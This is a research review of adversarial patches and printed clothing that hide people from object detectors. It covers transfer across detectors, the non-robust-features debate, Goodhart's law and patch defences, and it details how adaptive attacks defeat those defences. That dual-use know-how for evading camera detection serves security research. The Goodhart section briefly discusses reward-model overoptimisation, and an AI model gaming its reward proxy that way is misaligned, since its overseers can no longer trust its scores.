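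Printed patterns transferred less well. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well on other detectors. To find out why, Wu and colleagues photographed "paper dolls", printed pictures of people with small printed patches laid on top. These had no folds or difficult viewing angles, yet the patches worked only slightly better than on full-size posters. They concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera, for example compression and limited resolution.

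### When transfer fails

Tan and colleagues found much less regular transfer. Their table of AP for people on the INRIA images includes two versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image.

| Pattern | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 87.0% | 94.6% | 91.0% | 90.5% |
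| Random noise | 76.9% | 86.0% | 91.7% | 87.3% | 83.4% |
| Patch for YOLOv2 | 15.0% | 59.7% | 49.5% | 61.1% | 73.8% |
| Patch for YOLOv3 | 66.0% | 32.9% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Patch for Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 75.6% | 80.3% | 86.6% | 51.0% | 78.2% |

The patch for YOLOv2 again worked on every detector, though less well than in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The patch for YOLOv3 had little more effect than noise on the VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN, and less effect than noise on the ResNet50 version.

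The photographs used to make the patches may explain part of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues used the small INRIA collection, while Wu and colleagues used thousands of varied COCO images. When Wu and colleagues made a YOLOv2 patch from INRIA, it still worked well on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors. Thys and colleagues' patch, also made from INRIA, did not transfer well either. A patch that has to work on more varied photographs may depend less on the peculiarities of one detector.

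Another way to improve transfer is to optimise a patch against several detectors at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of detectors chosen from YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD, an older one-stage detector. The main method, AdvAD, uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so only the results on SSD test transfer. The other pairs leave out YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, which allows transfer to those detectors to be tested too. The table gives mAP on COCO.

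| Detector left out | White square | Patch made for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.8% | 28.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6% | 33.9% |
| SSD | 52.1% | 32.1% |

On detectors not used in the optimisation, the patches lowered mAP by 12 to 26 points more than a white square did. The patch made without YOLOv5 lowered YOLOv5's mAP further than a patch made for YOLOv5 and SSD, which left it at 33.1%. Zhu and colleagues give no mAP for clean images. They describe their physical tests without success rates, so the evidence for transfer comes from digital tests.

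Newer versions of a detector also seem vulnerable. Tan and colleagues made another patch for the small version of YOLOv5 and tested it on YOLOv7x, a much larger network. It lowered mAP from 95.2% to 59.4%, although they ran no noise control in this test.

There is less evidence about transformer-based detectors, and AdvAD's tests include none of these detectors. One of the few examples is the car texture that Di and colleagues tested. It was made for YOLOv3, but in simulation it also made RT-DETR, which is transformer-based, miss many more cars. It had almost no effect on the real car.

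### Shared data or similar networks?

Detectors may respond to the same pattern because they learned the same cues from similar photographs. The theory of non-robust features is one version of this explanation. But detectors also process images in similar ways, which might make them vulnerable to the same patterns whatever cues they learned.

Tan and colleagues favour similarity between networks as the explanation for why a patch made for one detector works on another, since many detectors use the same few backbones. Their results support this only in part. A patch made for Faster R-CNN with one backbone lowered AP by just 5 points more than noise did on Faster R-CNN with the other backbone, as one would expect if the backbone matters more than the rest of the design. But the patch for YOLOv3 had little effect on YOLOv4, even though YOLOv4 is its direct successor and shares much of its design.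 The patch for YOLOv2, a more distant relative, cut YOLOv4's AP almost in half.

The face detectors provide a clearer case of transfer through shared parts. Yang and colleagues made patches for three other detectors and tested them on their original one. The patch for Faster R-CNN lowered recall to 3.8%, but the researchers had used the original detector as Faster R-CNN's first stage. They had therefore optimised the patch against part of the target, so the result is not good evidence that Faster R-CNN produces especially general patterns. The patches for SSD and RetinaNet lowered recall to about 29%, which is about as much damage as the most effective of the pasted photographs did, so they may have transferred mainly because they resembled a face.

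Some of Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the features detectors use depend on their training data. YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN find objects in different ways, but a patch made for one worked on the other when both had been trained on COCO. Patches made with COCO-trained detectors also worked on versions of Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC, so the detectors needn't have been trained on the same photographs. However, both collections show similar everyday scenes, and detectors could learn similar cues from them.

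None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of the training data from the effect of the network's design. Nearly all the detectors are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and most of them started from classifiers trained on ImageNet. Even RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, first extracts features with convolutional layers. A better test would be to train one architecture on two collections of photographs with different cues for "person", and two unrelated architectures on the same collection. The data would be the better explanation if a patch transferred only between detectors trained on the same collection, and the design would be the better explanation if it transferred only between detectors with the same architecture.

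## Why does a cue that works on ordinary images fail when someone optimises against it?

Optimised patterns hide many more people and aircraft than random patterns of the same size do. The same gap appears in a simple calculation in which every cue predicts the object, so the gap doesn't by itself show that detectors rely on poor cues, such as coincidences in their training photographs.

### One stable cue and 400 weak ones

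Suppose that a program has to decide whether an object is present, and let y be +1 if it is and −1 if it isn't. The program measures one stable cue, s, which could be the object's outline. It also measures 400 weak cues, w₁ to w₄₀₀, which could be slight regularities in texture and colour:

s = y + noise

wᵢ = 0.1y + noise

The noise in each cue is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. A rule that uses only the stable cue reports an object when s is above 0. It misses an object whenever the noise is below −1, which happens 15.9% of the time. A single weak cue is almost useless, since a rule based on it would miss 46% of objects.

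Together, though, the weak cues are worth more than the stable one. The best linear rule gives each cue a weight in proportion to its mean, and reports an object when the following score is above 0:

S = s + 0.1 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₄₀₀)

When an object is present, the average score is 1 + 0.1 × 400 × 0.1 = 5. The variance is 1 + 0.1² × 400 = 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.24. The rule misses an object only if noise lowers the score by more than 5, or 5 / 2.24 = 2.24 standard deviations, which happens 1.3% of the time.

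Now suppose an attacker lowers every weak cue by 0.2 when an object is present. That is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, so no single cue looks unusual. But every change lowers the score, and together they lower it by 0.1 × 400 × 0.2 = 8. The average score falls from 5 to −3, and the rule misses 91% of objects.

If the 400 shifts have the same size but random signs, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves up or down by only 0.4 (0.1 × √400 × 0.2). This raises the score's variance from 5 to 5.16, and the rule misses 1.4% of objects.

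| Rule | No shifts | Random shifts | Directed shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cue only | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| All 401 cues | 1.3% | 1.4% | 91.0% |

The rule that uses all the cues is more accurate on ordinary images, but it is also the one open to attack. A developer who compared the two rules on ordinary images would choose it, and a test with random noise would seem to confirm that choice. The exact numbers mean little because real cues are not independent of one another, but the mechanism doesn't depend on those numbers.

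Using the weak cues was reasonable, because each one slightly predicts the object. After the attack, each averages −0.1 when an object is present, which is its normal average when there is none, so the cues are now as strong evidence against the object as they were for it. Against this attacker, the best linear rule would ignore the weak cues and have a miss rate of 15.9%. Adversarial training similarly gives up some accuracy on ordinary images to make a detector harder to attack.

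### Useful and robustly useful features

According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, image classifiers are in much the same position as the rule with 401 cues. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

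E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

This means that the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still predicts the label after the worst change δ in a set Δ of allowed changes:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature meets the first definition but not the second. In the worked example, leaving out the scaling, a weak cue has a usefulness of 0.1. A shift of 0.2 reduces this to −0.1, so the cue is useful but not robust. The same shift would reduce the stable cue's usefulness from 1 to 0.8, so that cue is robust.

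Whether a feature is robust depends on Δ. If the attacker could shift each cue by only 0.05, the weak cues would keep half their usefulness and count as robust. Ilyas and colleagues stress that people choose Δ, usually to match what looks to them like a small change. The training loss does not depend on Δ, so it rewards robust and non-robust features alike.

A non-robust feature can still be a strong predictor. Suppose a cue averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.02. It identifies the class almost perfectly because the averages are ten standard deviations apart, but a shift of 0.2 is enough to make it indicate the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this case for two classes with normal distributions. Their classifier measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, so a step that looks tiny to a person can be very large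 by the classifier's measure if the data vary little in that direction. They prove that, for a given total amount of variation, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in all directions.

Accuracy and robustness don't always conflict. Some problems have a rule that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces an equally accurate, fragile rule because nothing in the loss favours the robust one.

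### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to show that real photographs contain useful non-robust features. They started with an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a new label and made a small adversarial change so that the classifier gave the image that label. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat" but still look like a dog to people. They then trained a new classifier on these images with the new labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

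The new labels were chosen in two ways. In the random version, a dog could get any label, so its visible features didn't predict its label. In the fixed version, every image of one class got the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would get every dog in the test wrong. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

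| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifiers did much better than guessing, which would give about 10% and 11%, although every label they learned from looked wrong to a person or was right only by chance. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats and help to identify them. The fixed version is stronger evidence because the old class's visible features worked against the correct answer, whereas in the random version the changes may have added a trace of the new class's visible features.

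The researchers also ran the opposite experiment, rebuilding the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained classifier. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with some resistance to attack, which suggests that the weakness lies partly in the data and not only in the training method.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, one of several published responses, objects that the relabelling experiment may be a form of distillation, in which a new model learns to copy an old one from its answers. In a reply published with it, Ilyas and colleagues note that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying the old one's weights. They argue that it could copy only the old one's features, and that this would work only if those features were useful on real images, as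 they had claimed.

### Adversarial examples that are just bugs

Not every adversarial example contains such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made some that exploit nothing but the peculiarities of one network. He trained a target classifier f on CIFAR-10 along with ten more copies of the same architecture, each from a different random start. His attack looked for a small change that minimises

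L(f, x, y′) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the target towards the wrong label y′, and the second keeps the ten copies fᵢ on the correct label y. Changing a feature that all the networks had learned would affect the copies too, so the search has to avoid such features. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with these images. In the table, "wrong label learned" is the share of test images that the new classifier labelled with the wrong label their visible class was given in training.

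| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New training: correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New training: wrong label learned | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled the target classifier almost as often as the standard attack did, but its changes to the images had almost no effect on any other classifier. A new classifier trained on the altered images also learned nothing about the real classes from those changes. It learned from the visible objects instead, so it got nearly everything wrong.

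Even with the standard attack, the new classifier followed the visible features more often than the hidden ones (40.4% against 23.7%). With a different limit on the size of the change, it followed the hidden features slightly more often (33.2% against 27.3%). The accuracy in this kind of experiment therefore depends a good deal on the attack, and 43.7% is not a fixed measure of how much information non-robust features carry.

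Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no fragile features in the data. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and a tenth of them have the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Yet changes of 0.01 could fool a network almost every time if it had been trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images. Fitting the wrong labels had made the network fragile. Stopping the training after one pass through the images gave a robust network.

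Ilyas and colleagues accept both results but reply that they never claimed features were the only cause. Their main conclusion requires only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, because a classifier would then remain vulnerable even after every bug was fixed. They add that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, since the changes that failed to carry over to other networks were also the ones from which a network learned nothing useful.

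Nakkiran's criticism of the definition is harder to answer. He argues that every dataset has non-robust features by the 2019 definition, because one can add a fragile component that is inactive on ordinary images to any robust feature. The combined feature is useful and non-robust but reveals nothing about the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such combinations, but rely on the relabelling experiment to rule them out, since a classifier that had learned only the inactive component would do no better than chance on ordinary images. The experiment therefore supports their theory despite the weakness in its definition.

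### Are these features real?

The relabelling experiment both trains and tests classifiers with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful to a network that learns without labels. They built sets of images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One used labels, and the other three used only the images, teaching the network to recognise altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden parts or remove noise. They then trained a simple classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

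On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 with every method, while non-robust features fell to 0.307 with the worst method. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with labels but 0.141 with the noise-removal method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training and don't capture much about the objects. They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained in different ways. So the training task, as well as the photographs and the network's design, affects which patterns work on which models.

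For detectors, this objection changes how we describe the problem more than the problem itself. Developers train detectors on labelled boxes, so a shortcut that only helps predict those labels still lowers the training loss.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and not to unrelated quirks of the dataset. The researchers trained classifiers on relabelled images, as in the 2019 experiment, and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. The classifiers did better than chance, which would not be expected if the two kinds of feature were unrelated.

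With random relabelling, accuracy was 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. With fixed relabelling, which guards against traces of visible features, accuracy was 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet. The overlap is clear on ImageNet but slight on CIFAR-10, so the overlap probably accounts for only some of the features.

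### Telling the two kinds apart

If some adversarial examples exploit features and others exploit bugs, it matters how common each kind is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, proposed a way to measure this in January 2026. They train four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starts, show them the original image and the altered one, and compare their average outputs:

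JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ

Here f̃ is the average output of the copies, x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the picture now showed something else, so the change has altered features that they all use. A value near 0 means the problem is confined to the attacked classifier. Crawford and colleagues call this an adversarial bug.

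They attacked a standard classifier on CIFAR-10 and counted the successful examples with a value below 0.1. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, these made up 64.3% of the successes. The share fell to 39.6% at a limit of 3, 14.5% at a limit of 5 and 0.2% at a limit of 8. Bugs are therefore common only among the smallest changes. When an attack can make larger changes, it mostly uses features, presumably because training has shaped the network's gradient around them.

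The two kinds also respond differently to small changes in the image. Crawford and colleagues applied to both the random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Examples from the standard attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label.

The measure assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that copies of a network trained from different starting points learn nearly the same features. It also can't separate features of the data from weaknesses that every network of that architecture shares, because all the copies would have those weaknesses too. Crawford and colleagues think most examples lie between the two extremes.

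Crawford and colleagues used the measure to re-examine a disagreement about the companion experiment of 2019. In their replication, ordinary training on the rebuilt "robust" images gave a classifier that resisted 42.2% of attacks with changes of up to 3, but only 2.0% with changes of up to 8. The adversarially trained classifier that supplied the features resisted 83.2% and 61.6%. Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness and concluded that fragile features can't be the only source of vulnerability. But in the new tests, over 90% of the successful attacks at the larger size scored above 0.1 on the measure, so they did not look like bugs. Crawford and colleagues conclude that ordinary training had found new non-robust features in images that were supposed to have none, perhaps because robust features are themselves built from fragile parts.

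### How errors can be rare and yet close to every image

A classifier that does well on test photographs must make few errors on images of that kind, yet an optimiser can find an error very close to almost any photograph. Lu and colleagues raised this puzzle about all adversarial examples in their 2017 reply to the stop sign experiments. They suggested that the errors take up little of the space of images but run through it like "bubbles" or "tubes", so that almost every picture is near one.

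The worked example has the same two properties without any bubbles, since its boundary between "object" and "no object" is flat. Its rule misses only 1.3% of ordinary objects, but it misses 91% when each weak cue can be shifted by up to 0.2. If each of the 401 cues is one dimension, two objects typically lie about 28 units apart because their noise differs in every dimension. The boundary is only about 2.2 units from a typical object, in the one direction that combines all the cues.

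Ordinary objects rarely cross the boundary because their noise has no preferred direction. The average of an object's 400 weak cues has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The attack moves this average to −0.1, four standard deviations lower. Chance alone lowers the average that far for about 3 objects in 100,000, so a test set of ordinary photographs will almost never contain such a case.

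Real networks are not linear, and they probably have both kinds of error. The bugs Nakkiran produced behave much like the bubbles, since a slight rotation or crop usually moves an image out of them. The feature-based examples fit the flat boundary better.

Lu and colleagues were also puzzled by patterns that work from many positions. Two viewing angles and a distance give three quantities that can vary, so each such pattern implies a three-dimensional "sheet" of errors. They asked why a network's mistakes would line up with the way objects look from different sides. The network might have learned this from training photographs taken from many angles, but they saw no good evidence for that. They preferred the explanation that the close cropping might have made the patterns seem more robust than they were.

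Cropping can't be the whole answer, because later signs fooled detectors in uncropped video from a moving car. The results of Crawford and colleagues support the first answer, at least for small rotations and shifts. A network trained to recognise a feature when it is rotated or shifted will also respond to a rotated or shifted counterfeit of that feature. The search method also matters, because expectation over transformation rejects any pattern that works from only one position. Researchers are left with patterns that work from many positions, even if most errors don't.

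### From small changes to visible patches

The theory of non-robust features and all the experiments on it described above concern small changes to pixels, whereas a printed patch makes large, visible changes within a limited area.

The worked example also applies to a visible patch. Suppose the patch can change only 40 of the 400 weak cues but can shift each by 2 instead of 0.2. The total effect on the score is 0.1 × 40 × 2 = 8, the same as before, and the rule again misses 91% of objects. If the 40 shifts have random signs, it misses 2.6%. A visible patch can have the same advantage over noise as an invisible change because, in both cases, all the shifts push the score in one direction.

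The definitions also apply to patches, because Δ can be any set of changes. Δ would contain every printable pattern that fits in a square on a person's chest, and a robust feature would still predict "person" whatever is in the square. Many features that resist small changes would fail this test. Slight changes to the pixels in a picture of a teddy bear don't stop it looking like a bear, but a patch can add an entire bear to the scene, as one of the 2019 patches for YOLOv2 did.

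The theory fits visible patches least well here. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but several patches came to look like bears, faces or people with umbrellas. As the blurring test on stop signs also suggested, large patterns seem to rely on shapes and colours that resist small changes and that the detector learned because they work on ordinary images. The detector fails in how it combines these cues, since a strong enough cue in the wrong place can outweigh all the others.

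Two other findings suggest that patches exploit features more than bugs. Some patches transfer to other detectors and to retrained copies, which Nakkiran's examples hardly ever did. Physical patches also have to work despite changes in angle, distance and light, and such changes removed most bugs in tests by Crawford and colleagues. But those tests used small images, small changes and classifiers rather than detectors. Researchers could test the idea directly by repeating the relabelling experiment with patches. They would optimise patches to make a detector report people in empty scenes, train a new detector with those patches as its only examples of "person", and check whether it detects real people.

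### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart wrote, about UK monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) apply this idea to any case in which optimisation destroys the relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms and call whoever relies on the proxy the "regulator". For a detector, the goal is to know whether a person is there, the proxy is the score, and the regulator is whoever acts on the detections.

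Regressional Goodhart arises because an extreme proxy value is partly luck, so anyone who selects for the proxy also selects for noise. This effect explains little about printed patterns. In the worked example, the average score after the attack is −3, and someone searching only ordinary objects would have to look at about 5,800 to find one that scores that low or lower. The attacker instead reaches that score by changing the cues.

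Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes instead of selecting. In the variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the regulator sets the proxy directly and leaves the goal unchanged, like a teacher who changes the grades without teaching anyone anything. In ordinary photographs, a person's presence produces the cues, and the cues produce the score. A printed pattern does something close to metric manipulation, because it sets some of the cues directly while the person is still there. The keywords that Biggio and colleagues added to malicious PDF files worked the same way.

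Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, often because the regulator learned it from a limited range of cases. This describes visible patches well. In the 40-cue version of the example, the cues on ordinary images average close to 0.1 or −0.1 and hardly ever stray from those values by more than 0.5, but the patch moves the average to −1.9. A detector can't learn from its training data what to do with such values. Extremal Goodhart describes small changes to every pixel less well, because each cue keeps an ordinary value and only the combination is rare.

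The fourth category, adversarial Goodhart, covers failures caused by an agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two types. In "cobra effects", the regulator offers a reward and people earn it in unintended ways. In the story that gives the type its name, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. In adversarial misalignment, an agent acts on its own initiative because it knows which proxy the regulator will use. Printed patterns belong to the second type, since nobody rewards an attacker for a low score.

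Manheim and Garrabrant note that an adversary can work through any of the other mechanisms, so the label "adversarial" does not specify how an attack succeeds. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, similarly criticises the adversarial category for being very broad and for being defined by who acts, whereas the others are statistical. For printed patterns, the most informative description combines the categories. An adversary manipulates the metric and, if the pattern is a visible patch, pushes it to extreme values.

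The comparison is inexact because when a government targets an economic statistic, people throughout the economy may adapt, and the statistic can lose its meaning everywhere. A patch makes the detector's cues less reliable only for the person wearing it, so average accuracy on ordinary images gives no warning of the failure.

The adversary does not have to be very capable either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the same four categories to reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. Its experiments were not expected to show adversarial Goodhart, because the language models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. With a printed pattern, a person decides to fool the detector and an ordinary gradient search finds a pattern that does so.

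The harm from optimising a proxy also depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the proxy becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful. Large gaps make the strong form more likely.

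Attackers face the same problem, because they optimise against a simulation but need to fool a camera. The T-shirt pattern that Xu and colleagues found most effective in simulation did slightly worse on film than another version. The difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if the extra optimisation had gone into detail that the simulation preserved and the camera lost.

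## Can a detector be made to rely on the object rather than the cue?

The simplest defence removes the pattern from the image before passing it to the unchanged detector. This depends on a program being able to find the pattern and on enough of the person remaining visible afterwards. Other defences retrain the detector on attacked images, guarantee a result for patches up to a certain size, or change the signs or sensors instead of the model.

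### Finding and removing the patch

Programs search for patches in several ways. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi looks for small windows with unusually varied pixel values (high entropy) and fills in the suspicious area. SAC and NAPGuard each use a second network trained to recognise patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine such defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and pasted these into test photographs to get 94,000 images.

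The table gives AP for people, averaged over all the detectors and attacks, and the lowest AP for any combination of the two.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Differences from the rest of the image | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Sharp local contrast | 71.6% | 29.6% |
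| Ad-YOLO | Trained patch detector | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | Trained segmentation network | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the detector | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% |

Every defence raised average AP by at least 25 points, but some lowered AP in particular cases. With patches present, YOLOv7 had an AP of 65.1% with no defence, 63.7% with NutNet (the best defence overall) and 56.5% with DIFFender.

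A defence that finds patches accurately does not necessarily protect the detector well. NAPGuard located patches best, but fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet. When Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches, PAD did worse than many of the other defences, although it had been among the best in the digital tests. It found the patches but often mistook people for patches and removed the people from the image as well. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

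A trained patch finder can have the same weakness as the detector it protects, because it learns what patches look like from a limited set of examples. With SAC, AP was only 4.2% against the "invisibility cloak" pattern of Wu and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own, more varied patches, which did not include this pattern, and AP rose to 71.3%. The same retraining raised AP from 52.2% to 73.2% with NAPGuard, but only from 18.3% to 22.4% with Ad-YOLO.

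Zheng and colleagues also report that natural-looking patches get past most defences. SAC hardly located them, and NAPGuard raised AP by only 3 to 8 points, compared with 40 points for the 2019 patch. But the natural-looking patches were weak attacks. Without any defence, they left AP at 71% to 73%, compared with 34% for the 2019 patch, so a defence had much less to restore.

### Attacks that include the defence

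Most of these tests used patches optimised against the detector alone. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the patch against the defence and the detector together. This is straightforward if the gradient can pass through both. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as blanking every pixel above a threshold. The attacker can run that step normally but calculate the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged.

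Another method adds a term to the attack's loss:

L = L_hide + λ · L_found

L_hide is the usual loss for hiding the person, L_found measures how strongly the defence responds to the pattern, and λ sets the balance between them. Against LGS, L_found can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, as the loss for the 2019 patch already did.

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past most of the defences, SAC most easily, but that PAD held up well. They suggest that PAD's large segmentation network makes patches hard to optimise. DIFFender was less affected than NutNet, which they attribute to the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model. Neither explanation is reassuring, because both concern how hard it is for an attacker to find a patch rather than the detector itself. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked also seemed robust at first because the search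 was hard.

The argument for Jedi and Zmask is stronger. Zheng and colleagues think patches need the properties these defences detect, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. But both defences had low average AP even before the adaptive attacks, and the benchmark did not include patterned clothes.

### Nine defences and one set of clothes

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* begins by testing patches of different sizes against a defence called Feature Norm Clipping (FNC). Patches tend to produce unusually large values inside the network, so FNC limits how large those values can become. At first, the patch's sides were 0.2 times as long as the diagonal of the box around the person. If the box is 2.5 times as high as it is wide, the patch covers about 12% of it.

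At this size, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 37.3% without FNC and more than 53% with it, even when the researchers optimised the patch against FNC. They then enlarged the patch in steps until its sides were 1.5 times as long, which would cover about 26% of the same box. AP stayed above 60% for patches made without knowledge of FNC. For patches optimised against FNC, AP fell until FNC made no significant difference.

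The earlier example with 400 weak cues suggests that size matters so much because a larger pattern can spread its effect until no part of it stands out. Shifting 40 cues by 2 each did as much harm as shifting all 400 by 0.2. If a defence limits every shift to 0.5, the 40 large shifts lower the score by only 2, and the rule misses 9% of objects instead of 91%. The 400 small shifts are already below the limit, so the rule still misses 91%.

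Clothes create a further problem for defences that remove the pattern. Blanking out a square on the chest leaves the head, arms and legs visible, but blanking out a patterned shirt and trousers removes most of the person.

For the main test, the researchers optimised a shirt and trousers against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: one without a defence, one with FNC and one with adversarial training. Two people wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded if the detector produced no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with the wearer. The table compares these clothes with a set optimised against the undefended detector alone.

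| Defence | How it works | Clothes for the undefended detector | Jointly optimised clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on small changes to every pixel | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Masks areas with high entropy and contrast | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame around the image | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | Smooths sharp contrast | 28.1% | 82.8% |
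| Jedi | Fills in areas with high entropy | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | Limits unusual values in suspicious areas | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | Removes patches found by a trained network | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Removes patches found by a trained network | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | Limits large values throughout the network | 95.3% | 98.4% |

Three of the nine defences looked effective against the ordinary adversarial clothes. Adversarial training kept the attack's success rate to 5.5%, and LGS and IDBD kept it below 30%. But the joint set succeeded at least 64.8% of the time against each of the nine. Seven of them were not used in the optimisation, so the pattern transferred to them.

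The attack success rate was exactly the same with SAC or NAPGuard as with no defence, both for these clothes and for two other sets in the study. The defences probably never detected the cloth as a patch. But in a digital test with harmless random colours, SAC lowered the detector's AP from 88.5% to 48.5%. So a defence can fail to detect an adversarial garment and still make the detector miss people in ordinary clothes with busy patterns.

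The physical test was small, with percentages that are consistent with a total of 128 frames, and it had no filmed control with random clothes. The comparison between the two sets is more informative because both were tested against the same defence. From the front, the joint clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence, but most defences did better from the side, where less of the pattern is visible.

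### Looking for contrast at several scales

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a defence meant for clothes as well as patches. The method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), measures contrast at several scales and blurs the areas where it is unusually high. Wei Zhang, the paper's first author, had also led the clothing study.

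ASD converts the image to greyscale and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If the top pixels of a block are a and b and the bottom ones are c and d, the contrast is

F = √(h² + v² + g²)

where h = (b + d − a − c)/2, v = (c + d − a − b)/2 and g = (a + d − b − c)/2.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a block whose left side is 0.6 and right side is 0.3 has an F of 0.3, while one that goes from 0.50 to 0.45 has an F of 0.05. ASD averages F over neighbouring blocks and marks an area as suspicious if the result is above 0.17. It then replaces each block with a single value, (a + b + c + d)/2, and repeats the process on the smaller image, so the next level measures contrast over blocks twice as wide. Because this value is twice the average of the four it replaces, the threshold also doubles at each level.

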